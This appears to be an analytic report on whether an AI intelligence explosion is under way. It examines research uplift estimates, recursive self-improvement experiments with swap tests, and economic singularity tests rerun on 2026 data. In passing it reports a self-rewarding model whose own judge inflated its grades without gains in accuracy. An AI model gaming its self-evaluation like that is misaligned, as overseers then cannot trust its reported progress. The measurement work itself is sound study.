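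The third step is sensitive to how quickly ideas get harder to find. If algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year and has improved 2.5 times as fast for three months, it is about 0.6 doublings ahead of its old path. If *r* is 1, keeping up the new pace takes 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as much research input. If only labour can increase, that requires 1.5², or about 2.3, times as much labour, so the uplift needed rises from 6.25 to about 14. If *r* is 2, the uplift needed rises only to about 9. If *r* is 1 and the faster pace has lasted six months, it rises to above 30.

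Cotra notes that 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 from Anthropic's Slack polls. Two rough figures that agree are a little more convincing than one, but their agreement doesn't confirm any of the three assumptions. METR's developer trial also showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster.

Kwa worked in the opposite direction, from code output to uplift, and got a much lower estimate of 2.83. In the simplest version of that model, a tenfold uplift from coding alone would require a hundredfold rise in code per person. The two estimates don't directly contradict each other, because the eightfold rise in code was for April to June, while the Slack polls and METR's estimate describe October, and AI also helps with work other than coding. Under Greenblatt's equation, an uplift of 2.83 would make algorithmic progress about 1.77 times as fast. With the shares from Cotra's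 first step, overall progress would then be 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast, close to Anthropic's September estimate of at least 1.5.

Changing the starting assumption in Cotra's calculation narrows the gap further. If AI has made progress 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, instead of twice as fast, the first two steps give an uplift of 3.6 to 4.8. If Tadepalli is right about experiment compute, and there is now twice as much as on the old trend, the uplift needed halves to between 1.8 and 2.4. We therefore can't tell from benchmark scores alone whether Anthropic's researchers work twice as fast with AI or ten times as fast. Annual figures for experiment compute, which Anthropic already has, would narrow the range considerably.

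## Testing whether self-improvement compounds across generations

Anthropic's figures suggest that its models are improving faster, but too much changed at once to tell whether each model is better than the last at producing a successor. Small experiments can test this directly by fixing the underlying model, the budget and the tasks, and letting an AI system rewrite itself for several rounds. One successful rewrite is not enough for an explosion, because each version also has to be better than the last at proposing and choosing the next changes.

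### Why a rising score is not enough

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gives an example of how score gains can misrepresent an improver's skill. Two systems both score zero, but any improver would add 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second. If an early improver works on the first system and a later improver works on the second, the later one looks eight times as good, although both improvers are equally skilled. In a self-improvement run, the system and its improver change together, so watching more rounds doesn't separate their effects.

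Their solution is a swap test:

1. Take an earlier and a later improver from the same run.
2. Give both the same starting system and the same budget.
3. Let each one produce successors.
4. Compare the successors on tasks that played no part in the run.

The test scores an agent's successors, so it separates skill at improving agents from skill at the tasks. An agent could be excellent at fixing software bugs but poor at redesigning agents.

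Showing that gains compound requires a series of swap tests. If the improvers from three successive generations add 4, 5 and 6.5 points to the same system, the increase from one generation to the next is growing, whereas if they add 4, 5 and 5.3, it is shrinking. A single swap test between the first two generations can't distinguish these cases, because the results would be 4 and 5 points in both.

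Measured improvement can also come from luck. Suppose a loop tries 99 changes that have no real effect, and keeps any that beats the current best score on a noisy test. Chen and colleagues calculate that it will keep 4.2 of them on average, and that the measured score will rise by 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. A convincing experiment therefore needs held-out tasks and several independent runs.

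Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 60% tested the final system on tasks not used in selection, and only 22% checked the results of at least two complete runs. Of the 26 studies that claimed to have produced a better improver, four ran a swap test with matched budgets. Three of those tests favoured the later improver, and the fourth had mixed results.

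### Extendable methods and introspection

Chalmers argued that an explosion needs an "extendable method", a way of making intelligent systems that one can keep refining to make more intelligent ones. Buying a better model from another company wouldn't count, because the buyer learns nothing about how to make the next one.

Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in *Large Language Models*, examine whether language models could provide such a method. They take four goals that Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom expected almost any advanced intelligence to pursue, and match each with existing techniques.

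| Goal | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Preserving itself | Models that write and improve their own code |
| Keeping its goals unchanged | Automatic improvement of prompts |
| Becoming more intelligent | Learning from human feedback, step-by-step reasoning, self-generated rewards |
| Acquiring resources | Automated choice of model designs and training settings |

Some of these matches are loose. A model that finds a better prompt for maths problems hasn't made its goals more stable, and saving compute through a more efficient design is different from acquiring more of it.

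Their main condition is more specific. Let *c*(*t*) be the complexity of the code that the model can write after *t* rounds of self-improvement, and γ (gamma) the complexity of all the code needed to train such a model from scratch. The method is extendable once:

> c(t) > γ

This suggests a practical test. One could give a model an empty folder, ask it for the complete training code for a successor, run the code and see how good the successor is. But Ishizaki and Sugiyama ran no experiments, and they don't say how to measure either side of the inequality. They also assume that *c* rises each round until it reaches some maximum and that computing resources are ample.

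The condition is also too weak. A model could meet it by writing a slightly longer version of its own training code, even if the resulting successor were no better than itself. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, so the harder question is whether models can find changes worth coding.

Ishizaki and Sugiyama also model how many descendants a self-improving model would have. In their fastest equation, a large population *N* grows at a rate proportional to *N*³. With this growth exponent of 3, the population would become infinite at a finite date. The cubic term represents gains in efficiency and resources, but they have no data on its size. A growing population of equally capable models also wouldn't show that any of them was better at self-improvement.

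Zhang and colleagues propose a different necessary condition, which they call introspection. The idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann's argument that machines below some critical complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. He concluded that a self-reproducing machine must contain a description of itself. By analogy, an AI that improves itself entirely on its own would need to obtain and use a sufficiently complete description of the part it is changing. Zhang and colleagues find only "quasi-introspection" in current models, which can monitor some of their own behaviour but haven't been shown to have full access to how they work.

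Even if they are right, this wouldn't rule out an explosion in which people still take part. A company can give a model its source code, training records and test results, and engineers can fill the gaps. The threshold is also hard to test, because nobody has a measure of how complete a model's description of itself is. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change to a program is an improvement. This result is more practical, because it means working systems have to try changes out.

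### From self-rewarding models to self-modifying agents

In the self-rewarding scheme that Ishizaki and Sugiyama build on, a model answers prompts, grades its own answers and trains on the ones it grades highest. The trained model then repeats the cycle. Grading is the weak point. Chen and colleagues describe a related study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy against a hidden answer key stayed the same.

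The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) is a program that uses a language model to improve other programs. Its developers applied it to itself without changing the language model. They ran a matched swap test long before most others did, and it is the one test that Chen and colleagues classify as mixed.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) extended the idea to whole coding agents. It is named after a theoretical machine that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial, but DGM tests changes instead of proving them. It keeps an archive of agents and repeatedly picks one as a parent. A separate model usually reads a record of one of the parent's failures and proposes a change. The parent then edits its own code to produce a child, which is tested on a benchmark of real software problems. The best score rose from 20% to 50%. When the original agent did all the editing, the best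 score was 39%, and DGM's developers attributed the difference to compounding self-improvement.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) reanalysed the public records and found little support for that explanation. A typical edit fixed about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six others, and there was no sign that better agents made better edits. The paper then simulated edits that had no effect on average, using DGM's rules to select among the results. The median best score across simulations was 51%, almost exactly what DGM achieved. This doesn't prove that selection caused the whole rise, but it shows that the rise can be explained without agents getting better at improving themselves. Self-editing did have the advantage that a larger share of the new agents worked at all.

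DGM's procedure for suggesting changes was fixed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made it editable by combining the agent that does the tasks and the agent that makes the changes into one program. Over 100 rounds, the system's accuracy at predicting which research papers a conference would accept rose from zero to a median of 71% across five runs. When the agent that makes the changes could not be edited, the median stayed at zero. On a coding benchmark, the system reached 26.7%, no better than the original DGM's 30.7%, though it also started lower.

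They also measured skill at improving agents separately. They froze an improver, ran it for 50 rounds on a new task, and recorded how far its best agent beat the starting one. The task was grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. The original improver's median gain was zero, while improvers that had evolved on other tasks achieved a large gain.

Chen and colleagues don't count this as a swap test, because each evolved improver brought its own task-solving agent. The November version of *Hyperagents* reports another comparison, in which the improver accounts for nearly all of the benefit. This is good evidence that the improver got better, but the baseline was easy to beat. The original agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so fixing the format alone could produce a gain. *Hyperagents* doesn't claim to have shown accelerating improvement.

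*SelfSearch* (2026) provides a more modest comparison on software problems. Keeping the improver fixed lowered the average success rate by 1.7 percentage points with one model and 2.9 with another. Letting the improver change therefore helped over a whole run, but this is weaker evidence than a swap test would give, because the fixed and changing improvers worked on different agents.

AI systems that search for algorithms usually improve the algorithms rather than themselves. AlphaEvolve, for example, changes programs and keeps those that do best on an automatic test. It has found better algorithms and hardware designs, which could speed up AI research if people used them. A newer system, EvoX, also revises its search rules, but better search results alone wouldn't show that the new rules are better at producing further improvements.

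### Two swap tests from 2026

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day run of the AIDE² system. An outer agent proposed 99 rewrites of an inner research agent, and the system kept a rewrite only if it raised the inner agent's grade on hidden data. It kept seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

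The run's seven accepted improvements are not many more than the 4.2 that luck would produce in Chen and colleagues' simplified model, and two further runs accepted only two and four. The held-out results are more convincing, because the final agent beat the original and matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that played no part in selection. But the improvements didn't come faster as the run went on, which is unsurprising because the outer agent never changed. The first two came within six steps, and the other five followed at intervals of 8 to 22 steps.

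Srikanth and colleagues tested whether the loop had also produced a better improver. They promoted an agent from step 47 to the outer role and compared it with the engineers' agent, which had driven the original run. Each completed three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same inner agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the promoted agent and 0.782 for the engineers'. The promoted agent got close to its final grade in about half as many steps, but Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive. With three runs per agent, they could detect only a difference of more than twice the normal spread between runs. Reliably detecting a difference of half the normal spread would take more than 60 runs per agent, which was beyond their budget.

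The clearest positive result comes from *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Its system, MetaRSI-v1, changes a model's training data, its weights and the scaffold around it. After each round, another agent revises the improver's instructions. The first round raised an open model's average score on four benchmarks by 10.9 points, from about 40. In the second round, the original improver and the revised one each worked on a separate copy of the improved system. The original added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2.

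After five rounds, the total gain was 26.2 points with revisions to the improver and 20.7 without. The gain per round still shrank, to 1.4 points with revisions and 0.7 without by the fifth round. The average score was only about 66 by then, so a lack of room on the benchmarks can't fully explain the decline. The improver got better, but not fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Tan and colleagues also budgeted the revisions separately, so the revised improver had somewhat more resources. Only the second round was a clean swap test, because the two improvers worked on different systems after that.

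Six leading models showed the same pattern when they revised their own scaffolds. On a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, their average score started at 80.0 and rose by 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points over three rounds. The gains shrank only partly because scores were nearing the maximum, since each round also eliminated a smaller share of the remaining failures (37%, then 22%, then 12%).

### Classifying the evidence

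The November 2026 roadmap by Liu and colleagues distinguishes three kinds of progress towards recursive self-improvement. Researchers can make the improver itself editable, produce a line of successively stronger agents, or show under controlled conditions that a later improver produces larger gains than an earlier one. The table applies these distinctions to the main experiments.

| System | What improved | What people supplied | Kind of evidence | Did gains grow? |
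|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding models | Answers, by the model's own grading | Starting data, grading instructions, training method | Stronger models | Self-awarded grades can't show it |
| STOP | A program for improving code | The language model and the tasks | Editable improver, swap test | Mixed result |
| DGM | Coding agents | The model, selection rules and benchmark | Stronger agents | No sign that better agents made better edits |
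| Hyperagents | Agents and their improver | The model, selection rules and tests | Editable improver, controlled comparison | Better improver, but no acceleration shown |
| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms and hardware designs | The problems and automatic tests | Better products | Not a test of the improver |
| AIDE² | A research agent's scaffold | The models, outer agent, tasks and selection rule | Stronger agents, swap test | Inconclusive |
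| MetaRSI-v1 | Data, scaffold, weights and improver | The tests, release rules and types of change allowed | Controlled comparison | Better improver, but gains faded |

None of these experiments shows gains that grow from one generation to the next. Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AIDE² and MetaRSI-v1, whose results they consider specific to their settings.

### From a small loop to a whole company

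A company's progress could continue even if one of these experiments reached a plateau. Most of the systems change only the code around a fixed model, and good changes of that kind may run out quickly. Tan and colleagues argue that their loop can only make better use of the model's existing abilities, and that going further requires outside information. A company can get such information in many ways, such as training a larger model, collecting new data, running new kinds of experiment or dropping a method that has stopped working.

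Several loops can also sustain one another when each would fade alone. Burtsev shows this for groups of laboratories, using the reproduction number that compares the boost from an improvement with the rising difficulty of research. Suppose two similar laboratories each have a number of 0.8, so that their own gains fade. If each also gets a boost of 0.4 from the other's improvements, the number for the pair is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, and gains grow. The same could happen inside a company if better data helped the people who write training code and better training code helped the people who produce data. An experiment that tested only scaffolds would not detect this effect.

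Self-improvement that compounds in a small experiment may not compound at a company. MetaRSI-v1's revised improver achieved gains about 1.5 times as large as the original's. If a company devoted 5% of its research effort to that kind of work and AI made that work 1.5 times as fast, research as a whole would speed up by less than 2%. Many improvements also never reach the next model. In Burtsev's equation, if AI's potential boost to research is 1.5 times what is needed to offset rising difficulty, but only half of that boost survives testing and integration, the reproduction number is 0.75 and gains fade. Each generation also takes much longer at a company, because its main models take months to train.

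The experiments also mostly involve work that a computer can check. Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% relied on targets such as software tests or exact answers. A company can't use such a test to decide which model to train next.

A company could run a more realistic swap test with its own models. It could give an older and a newer model the same code, data and compute, and have each develop a small language model from start to finish. Staff would compare the results on tests that neither model had seen, and repeat the process with every new generation. Using small models would keep the cost down. But methods that work on small models sometimes fail at full scale, so the company would also need to check a few of the winning methods in larger training runs.

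## Looking for an explosion in economic data

The last of the four claims behind an intelligence explosion is that the acceleration lasts long enough to transform the world. If it did, it would eventually show up in economic growth, which governments have measured for decades.

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, ran the fullest set of economic tests from before today's AI. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) asked whether information technology was about to make the whole economy grow faster and faster. He set the threshold for a "singularity" at economic growth of 20% a year, at which an economy doubles in less than four years, so the term here means neither Vinge's upheaval nor a mathematical infinity.

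### Why the answer depends on substitution

The cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, according to Nordhaus (2017), yet economic growth did not accelerate sharply. Nordhaus's explanation is that "the economy does not run on bits alone". Nearly everything people buy also takes labour, energy or materials.

His model therefore has two inputs. One is information capital, such as computers and software, with quantity *K* and quality *A*. The other, *L*, stands for everything else, and Nordhaus calls it labour for simplicity. Output *Y* then grows as follows:

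> growth of Y = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L

α (alpha) is the percentage by which output rises when effective information capital, *A* × *K*, rises by 1%. In a competitive economy, α equals information capital's share of national income. If effective information capital grows 20% a year, it adds 2 percentage points to annual output growth when α is 10%, and 16 points when α is 80%.

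Whether α rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which researchers also use for labour and compute in AI research. In the standard version of the model, the ratio of information capital's income to all other income is proportional to (A × K / L)^((σ−1)/σ). The table shows how a share that starts at 10% changes.

| σ | After a tenfold rise in effective information capital | After a thousandfold rise | After a millionfold rise |
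|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1.25 | 15% | 31% | 64% |
| 2 | 26% | 78% | 99% |

If σ is below 1, computers become so cheap that they hardly matter to the economy, however good they get, but if it is above 1, they gradually come to dominate it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) states the general rule that long-run growth requires technology that makes labour more productive when capital and labour are poor substitutes, but when they are good substitutes, accumulating capital is enough. Growth could then approach the pace at which compute accumulates, which the paper puts at 20–30% a year.

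To see how long this might take, Nordhaus ran a simulation with constant labour, information capital that improves 10% a year, and a σ of 1.25. Growth passed 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passed 80%, and went "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wage growth also accelerated, reaching 200% a year in year 80, even though workers' share of income was shrinking towards zero.

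This growth is super-exponential, but output stays finite at every date. Once information capital earns nearly all income, part of the growth rate is proportional to *Y*/*K*, which rises 10% a year and so doubles about every seven years. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out that Nordhaus doesn't distinguish this case from one in which output becomes infinite at a finite date.

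*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) does predict infinite output in finite time, because it changes what drives *A*. In Nordhaus's model, *A* improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy does, whereas in the newer model economic activity produces data, which makes automation more productive. Suppose *A* is proportional to Y^ω, where ω (omega) is a small positive number, and output is proportional to *A* × *K*. Then output is proportional to K^(1/(1−ω)). Because people invest part of output in new capital, the growth exponent *p* for capital is also 1/(1−ω), which is above 1. Even an ω of 0.1 gives a *p* of about 1.11. The model also doesn't need Nordhaus's assumption that labour and capital are good substitutes, so if it is right, a low measured elasticity would be weaker evidence against explosive growth.

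### What Nordhaus found

The 2015 paper had six tests of production and one of consumer spending, and five of the seven came out negative. The 2017 revision dropped two of the production tests, on wages and on the price of capital goods, and added one on substitution and one on unmeasured productivity. The published version is Nordhaus (2021). Its six tests, as listed in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), match those in the revision. The results below come from the revision.

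| Test | Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found for the US | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1, with recent estimates from 0.7 to about 1.25 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s, and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Weakly positive |
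| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Fell 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | From 1990 to 2012, intellectual property rose from 4.6% to 6.4%, but information-processing equipment fell from 4.5% to 3.7% | Weakly positive |
| Productivity growth that official figures miss | Faster growth outside the computer industry, as users benefit from unmeasured improvements | No broad acceleration | Negative |

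Nordhaus also looked at whether consumers shifted their spending towards the goods whose prices fell fastest. Across 89 categories between 1929 and 2012, they tended to shift it away from those goods, which slowed growth by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. He concluded that even a shift towards them couldn't produce a singularity without substitution in production.

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends in a straight line and found that they would take about a century to reach the levels at which growth explodes in his simulation. He concluded that the singularity was not near. In the introduction to the published paper, he calls this conclusion tentative and says the tests can give early warning.

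The estimate of a century is much less certain than the rest of the analysis. Growth in Nordhaus's own model accelerates, so extrapolating in a straight line could badly overestimate the time left. In an online discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter objected that it relies on fairly little short-term data and a model with very strong assumptions about technological change.

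### Rerunning the tests in late 2026

Nordhaus chose the tests before language models became useful, so the data since then are a fair check. The Stanford lab tracks twelve series, partly based on his list. It compares each with the range expected if the series had stayed around its 2010 level. A result in the top 5% of that range counts as strong evidence of a transformation, and one in the next 15% as mild evidence. On 1 July 2026, two series showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation.

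If nothing had changed since 2010, chance would put about 2.4 of the twelve series in the top two categories, so six is more than expected. But a series that has risen at the same pace since the 1990s, without accelerating, will also be well above its 2010 level by now. Both of the "strong" series are like this, as the lab describes each as continuing its historical upward trend.

The newest official figures are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December. With these and the Stanford data, the tests now look like this:

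| Test | Evidence in 2026 | Has the verdict changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | No timely, consistent estimates | No, still ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Labour productivity up 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle | Better, but still negative |
| Capital's share of income | 47.3% in the nonfarm business sector, the highest since at least 1947 | No, still weakly positive |
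| Capital relative to output | Investment in AI is surging, but economists disagree about what the test predicts | From negative to unclear |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Software and research still gaining, and information equipment recovering | Still positive, and stronger |
| Productivity growth that official figures miss | No regularly updated estimate | No evidence for a change |

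Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. One quarter means little, and even the increase over a full year is uncertain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put it at 2.1% in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), then at 2.4% in December.

Productivity growth of 2.3% a year is clearly better than in the previous cycle but almost the same as the average of 2.2% since 1947, which is the more informative comparison. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, is more optimistic. He estimated that productivity rose about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and thought the country was moving out of the investment phase of AI (Fortune, 2026). Nordhaus mainly used total factor productivity, which also removes the effect of having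 more capital, and the Stanford data show no break in that measure.

FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) fitted a simple statistical model to US growth since late 2020. Under that model, a single quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10% would be compelling evidence against the old trend, while 5% would be within the normal range. Business output grew at 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026. FAI also checked an economic forecast that Kurzweil made in 2001, which implied growth of at least 3.5% a year from about 2002. Between then and 2024, growth exceeded that rate only in 2004 and 2021.

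Workers' share has fallen to 52.7%, the lowest in the Bureau's series, which leaves 47.3% for capital. At the 0.47 points a year that Nordhaus used, capital's share would reach 80% in about 70 years, around 2096. His original estimate was 2100, so the projected date has barely changed after a decade of progress in AI. Capital's share would have to rise by more than three points a year to reach 80% by 2036.

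Even 47.3% overstates how close the threshold is, because it includes depreciation, the income of self-employed people and the returns on ordinary buildings and machines, while the share in Nordhaus's model covers only information capital. The rise also began well before language models, and Nordhaus didn't claim to know its cause.

### What the data-centre boom can tell us

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and that forecasts for 2026 were about twice that. The firms spent $155 billion in 2022. With US output at roughly $30 trillion, their spending would rise from about 1.3% of output in 2025 to 2.5% in 2026, although some of the money goes abroad.

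That is a very large investment for five companies, but it changes the country's total capital slowly. If existing capital were worth twice a year's output, for example, investing 2.5% of output would raise the total by 1.25%, before subtracting chips that wear out or become obsolete.

The ratio of capital to output might also move in either direction during an explosion. The Stanford lab left this test out because capital might first grow faster than output, raising the ratio, and later become so productive that the ratio falls. Nordhaus avoids part of the problem by adjusting capital for quality. But in his model, output eventually becomes proportional to quality-adjusted capital, so the adjusted ratio stops rising as growth explodes.

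The spending is better evidence of what companies expect than of what AI has done. Wachter and Wachter argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in proportion to their investment, and they use that investment to infer how large a productivity boom the firms expect. Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, interprets the same spending as the peak of a bubble and expects AI's effect on overall productivity to disappoint. Either view could explain why companies are building so much now. Building data centres also adds directly to measured economic output, whether or not the AI inside them proves useful.

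The clearest change since Nordhaus wrote is in information equipment. He was surprised to find that its share of capital had fallen, but the Stanford data show its share of business equipment back at the level of the early 2000s. That earlier level followed the dot-com boom, which didn't lead to explosive growth, so the recovery is weak evidence that explosive growth is coming now.

Two estimates suggest that unmeasured productivity is far too small to hide growth of 20%. FAI quotes Kurzweil's argument that official figures miss most of the value of free digital products, including more than $1 trillion a year that Americans get from social media. The US economy was producing about $21 trillion a year around 2019, so if the missing trillion had built up over 15 years, it would have added only about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. Nordhaus's rough estimate for personal internet use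 between 1995 and 2015 was 0.04 points.

### Jobs and pay

Vinge predicted that machines would take over increasingly high-level jobs, which should show up in employment before it shows up in growth. According to Fortune, the US added 181,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 1.46 million in 2024, while output kept growing. That pattern is consistent with AI doing work that new employees would have done.

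But these totals cover every kind of job, so they don't show whether the slowdown was worst in higher-level work, as Vinge's prediction would suggest. The slowdown could also have other causes, such as high interest rates, which make it more expensive for companies to expand, or the heavy hiring that many technology companies did during the pandemic.

Better data could help separate the effects of AI and borrowing costs on hiring. If AI is responsible for the weaker hiring, hiring should weaken further as models improve, mostly in occupations whose tasks AI can do, and output per worker should rise in those occupations. If borrowing costs are responsible, hiring should recover when they fall.

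Weak hiring also makes the productivity figures harder to interpret. Productivity rose so fast in the third quarter of 2026 because business output grew while hours worked didn't change. AI may have contributed, but companies nervous about the economy may also get by with fewer people for a while, which raises output per hour without any new technology.

Wages are another test, which Nordhaus included in 2015 and later dropped. His simulation predicts that wage growth will accelerate. Hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose only 0.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with about 1.1% a year from 2000 to 2013 by a slightly different measure.

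That result is negative, but the prediction applies only if all workers are alike. Nordhaus also considers an economy in which machines can replace one group of workers perfectly and another only in part. The first group's wages fall with the price of machines, while the second group's rise rapidly. His example of the first group is the "lightning calculators", whom nineteenth-century businesses valued for adding columns of figures quickly until mechanical calculators made the skill worthless. Average pay could therefore grow slowly even if some workers gained a lot and others lost.

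### Could an explosion begin without showing up?

Someone who expects an explosion can object that economic data will show it too late, because research inside an AI company can accelerate long before hospitals and builders change how they work. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026), a reprint from The Economist, notes that personal computers were widespread for years before productivity growth picked up. Much of the gain in the 1990s came from retailers that had reorganised their logistics and stock around computers. In February 2026, AI had not yet reached that stage. Executives in one study used it for about 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity.

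The arithmetic supports the objection. If AI companies accounted for 0.5% of the economy and doubled their output in a year without affecting anyone else, total growth would rise by half a percentage point. That would be easy to overlook, since the Bureau's estimate of annual productivity growth moved by 0.3 points in one month of revisions. And if a company improves its models tenfold but charges its customers the same, the statistics may record little or no extra output. Normal growth is therefore only weak evidence that AI research isn't accelerating inside a few companies.

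Financial markets could react sooner, because they depend on what people expect. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, so they demand higher interest rates. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab therefore includes the real interest rate on ten-year government bonds in its tracker. The lab rated this indicator as neutral in June and as mild evidence in July. Phil Trammell, an economist at the lab, wrote in the June version that there was still little evidence of rapid automation in economic data. Rates could stay low if investors fail to anticipate an explosion, and government borrowing can push them up without one.

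Many economists would reply that, besides the delay, the slowest tasks may limit growth permanently. Suppose AI makes half of the work in the economy virtually free and nothing else changes. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, total output can at most double, however good the AI becomes. A doubling over 30 years would add 2.3 percentage points to annual growth, and a doubling over ten years would add about 7. The faster doubling would be obvious in the data but still well short of Nordhaus's 20%.

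Nordhaus describes the longer-term question as a race between automating existing tasks and inventing new ones that people do better. In the past, new tasks have kept people employed. He thinks superintelligent machines could automate tasks faster than new ones appear, because the machines would do the automating themselves. The remaining half of the work would then shrink, and the limit on output would rise with every task that machines learned.

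The example also shows a weakness in two of the tests. As AI makes half the work cheaper, people spend a shrinking share of their money on it, because they still need the other half. Information capital's share of income and its share of all capital could therefore both fall while AI was doing half of the economy's work. Productivity growth is a better test in this respect, since it would rise whether or not the slow tasks held the economy back.

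## How far evaluation results count as evidence

Most results so far fit more than one hypothesis. We weigh a result by comparing how probable it would be under each one. The ratio of two such probabilities is the likelihood ratio. If a result has a 60% chance under one hypothesis and a 20% chance under a rival, the ratio is 3, and seeing the result triples the odds of the first hypothesis against the rival. A result with a 60% chance under both has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

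### Three explanations of a speed-up

When AI progress appears to speed up, there are three main explanations:

- An explosion is approaching. AI's own research work is raising the pace, and each rise leads to another.
- Progress is still a steady exponential. The apparent speed-up comes from measurement error or from the choice of benchmarks.
- There has been a one-off jump. Something such as a new kind of training or a wave of hiring raised capability or its pace once, and nothing will keep raising it.

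The numbers in the next table are illustrative, not estimates. If an explosion is approaching, a clear speed-up is likely, though a bottleneck could delay it or saturated benchmarks could hide it. A speed-up is unlikely if progress is steady, and a jump might or might not be large enough to notice.

| Hypothesis | Probability beforehand | Chance of seeing a clear speed-up | Product | Probability afterwards |
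|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching explosion | 20% | 70% | 14% | 38% |
| Steady exponential | 50% | 15% | 7.5% | 21% |
| One-off jump | 30% | 50% | 15% | 41% |

The last column divides each product by the total of the products, 36.5%. The probability of steady progress drops from 50% to 21%, because the speed-up is 4.7 times as likely under an explosion as under steady progress. But the speed-up is only 1.4 times as likely under an explosion as under a jump, so it hardly helps to decide between those two, and the jump remains slightly more probable.

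A second rise would be much more informative. Suppose that in 2027 the pace reaches at least 1.5 times its 2026 level, while research staff and experiment compute grow no faster than before. The probability of this might be 60% under an explosion, 10% under a jump and 5% under steady progress.

| Hypothesis | Probability now | If the pace rises again | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching explosion | 38% | 82% | 21% |
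| Steady exponential | 21% | 4% | 27% |
| One-off jump | 41% | 15% | 51% |

The likelihood ratio of an explosion to a jump is now 6. If the pace doesn't rise again, the probability of an explosion will fall back to about where it started.

People can also read the same result correctly and still disagree because they started with different probabilities. Someone who began with 2% for an explosion, 70% for steady progress and 28% for a jump would end up at 5%, 41% and 54% after the first speed-up, and would still think an explosion unlikely. Others disagree about how likely the result is under each hypothesis. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so even people who have seen all of it could assign different likelihood ratios.

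### The case that the evidence is strong

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) apply METR's findings about Anthropic to the group's forecasts. They estimate that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical pace, which puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. The figure is 1.6 when the comparison is with the pace Anthropic would have today without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of such a large effect by November at under 4%.

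The whole team now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They reached these forecasts by several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
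|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste (judgement about which experiments to run) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
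| Keeping only those runs of the group's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but they aren't five independent pieces of evidence, because most depend on METR's assessment or on self-reports by Anthropic and its staff. METR also wouldn't be surprised by an acceleration factor of only 1.3. If AI accounted for 80% of that acceleration, the 1.7 figure would fall to about 1.24.

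The last method also assumes that the model's few successful runs succeeded for the right reasons. That is doubtful because a model becomes suspect when it gives an event less than a 4% chance and the event happens. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no strong conclusions.

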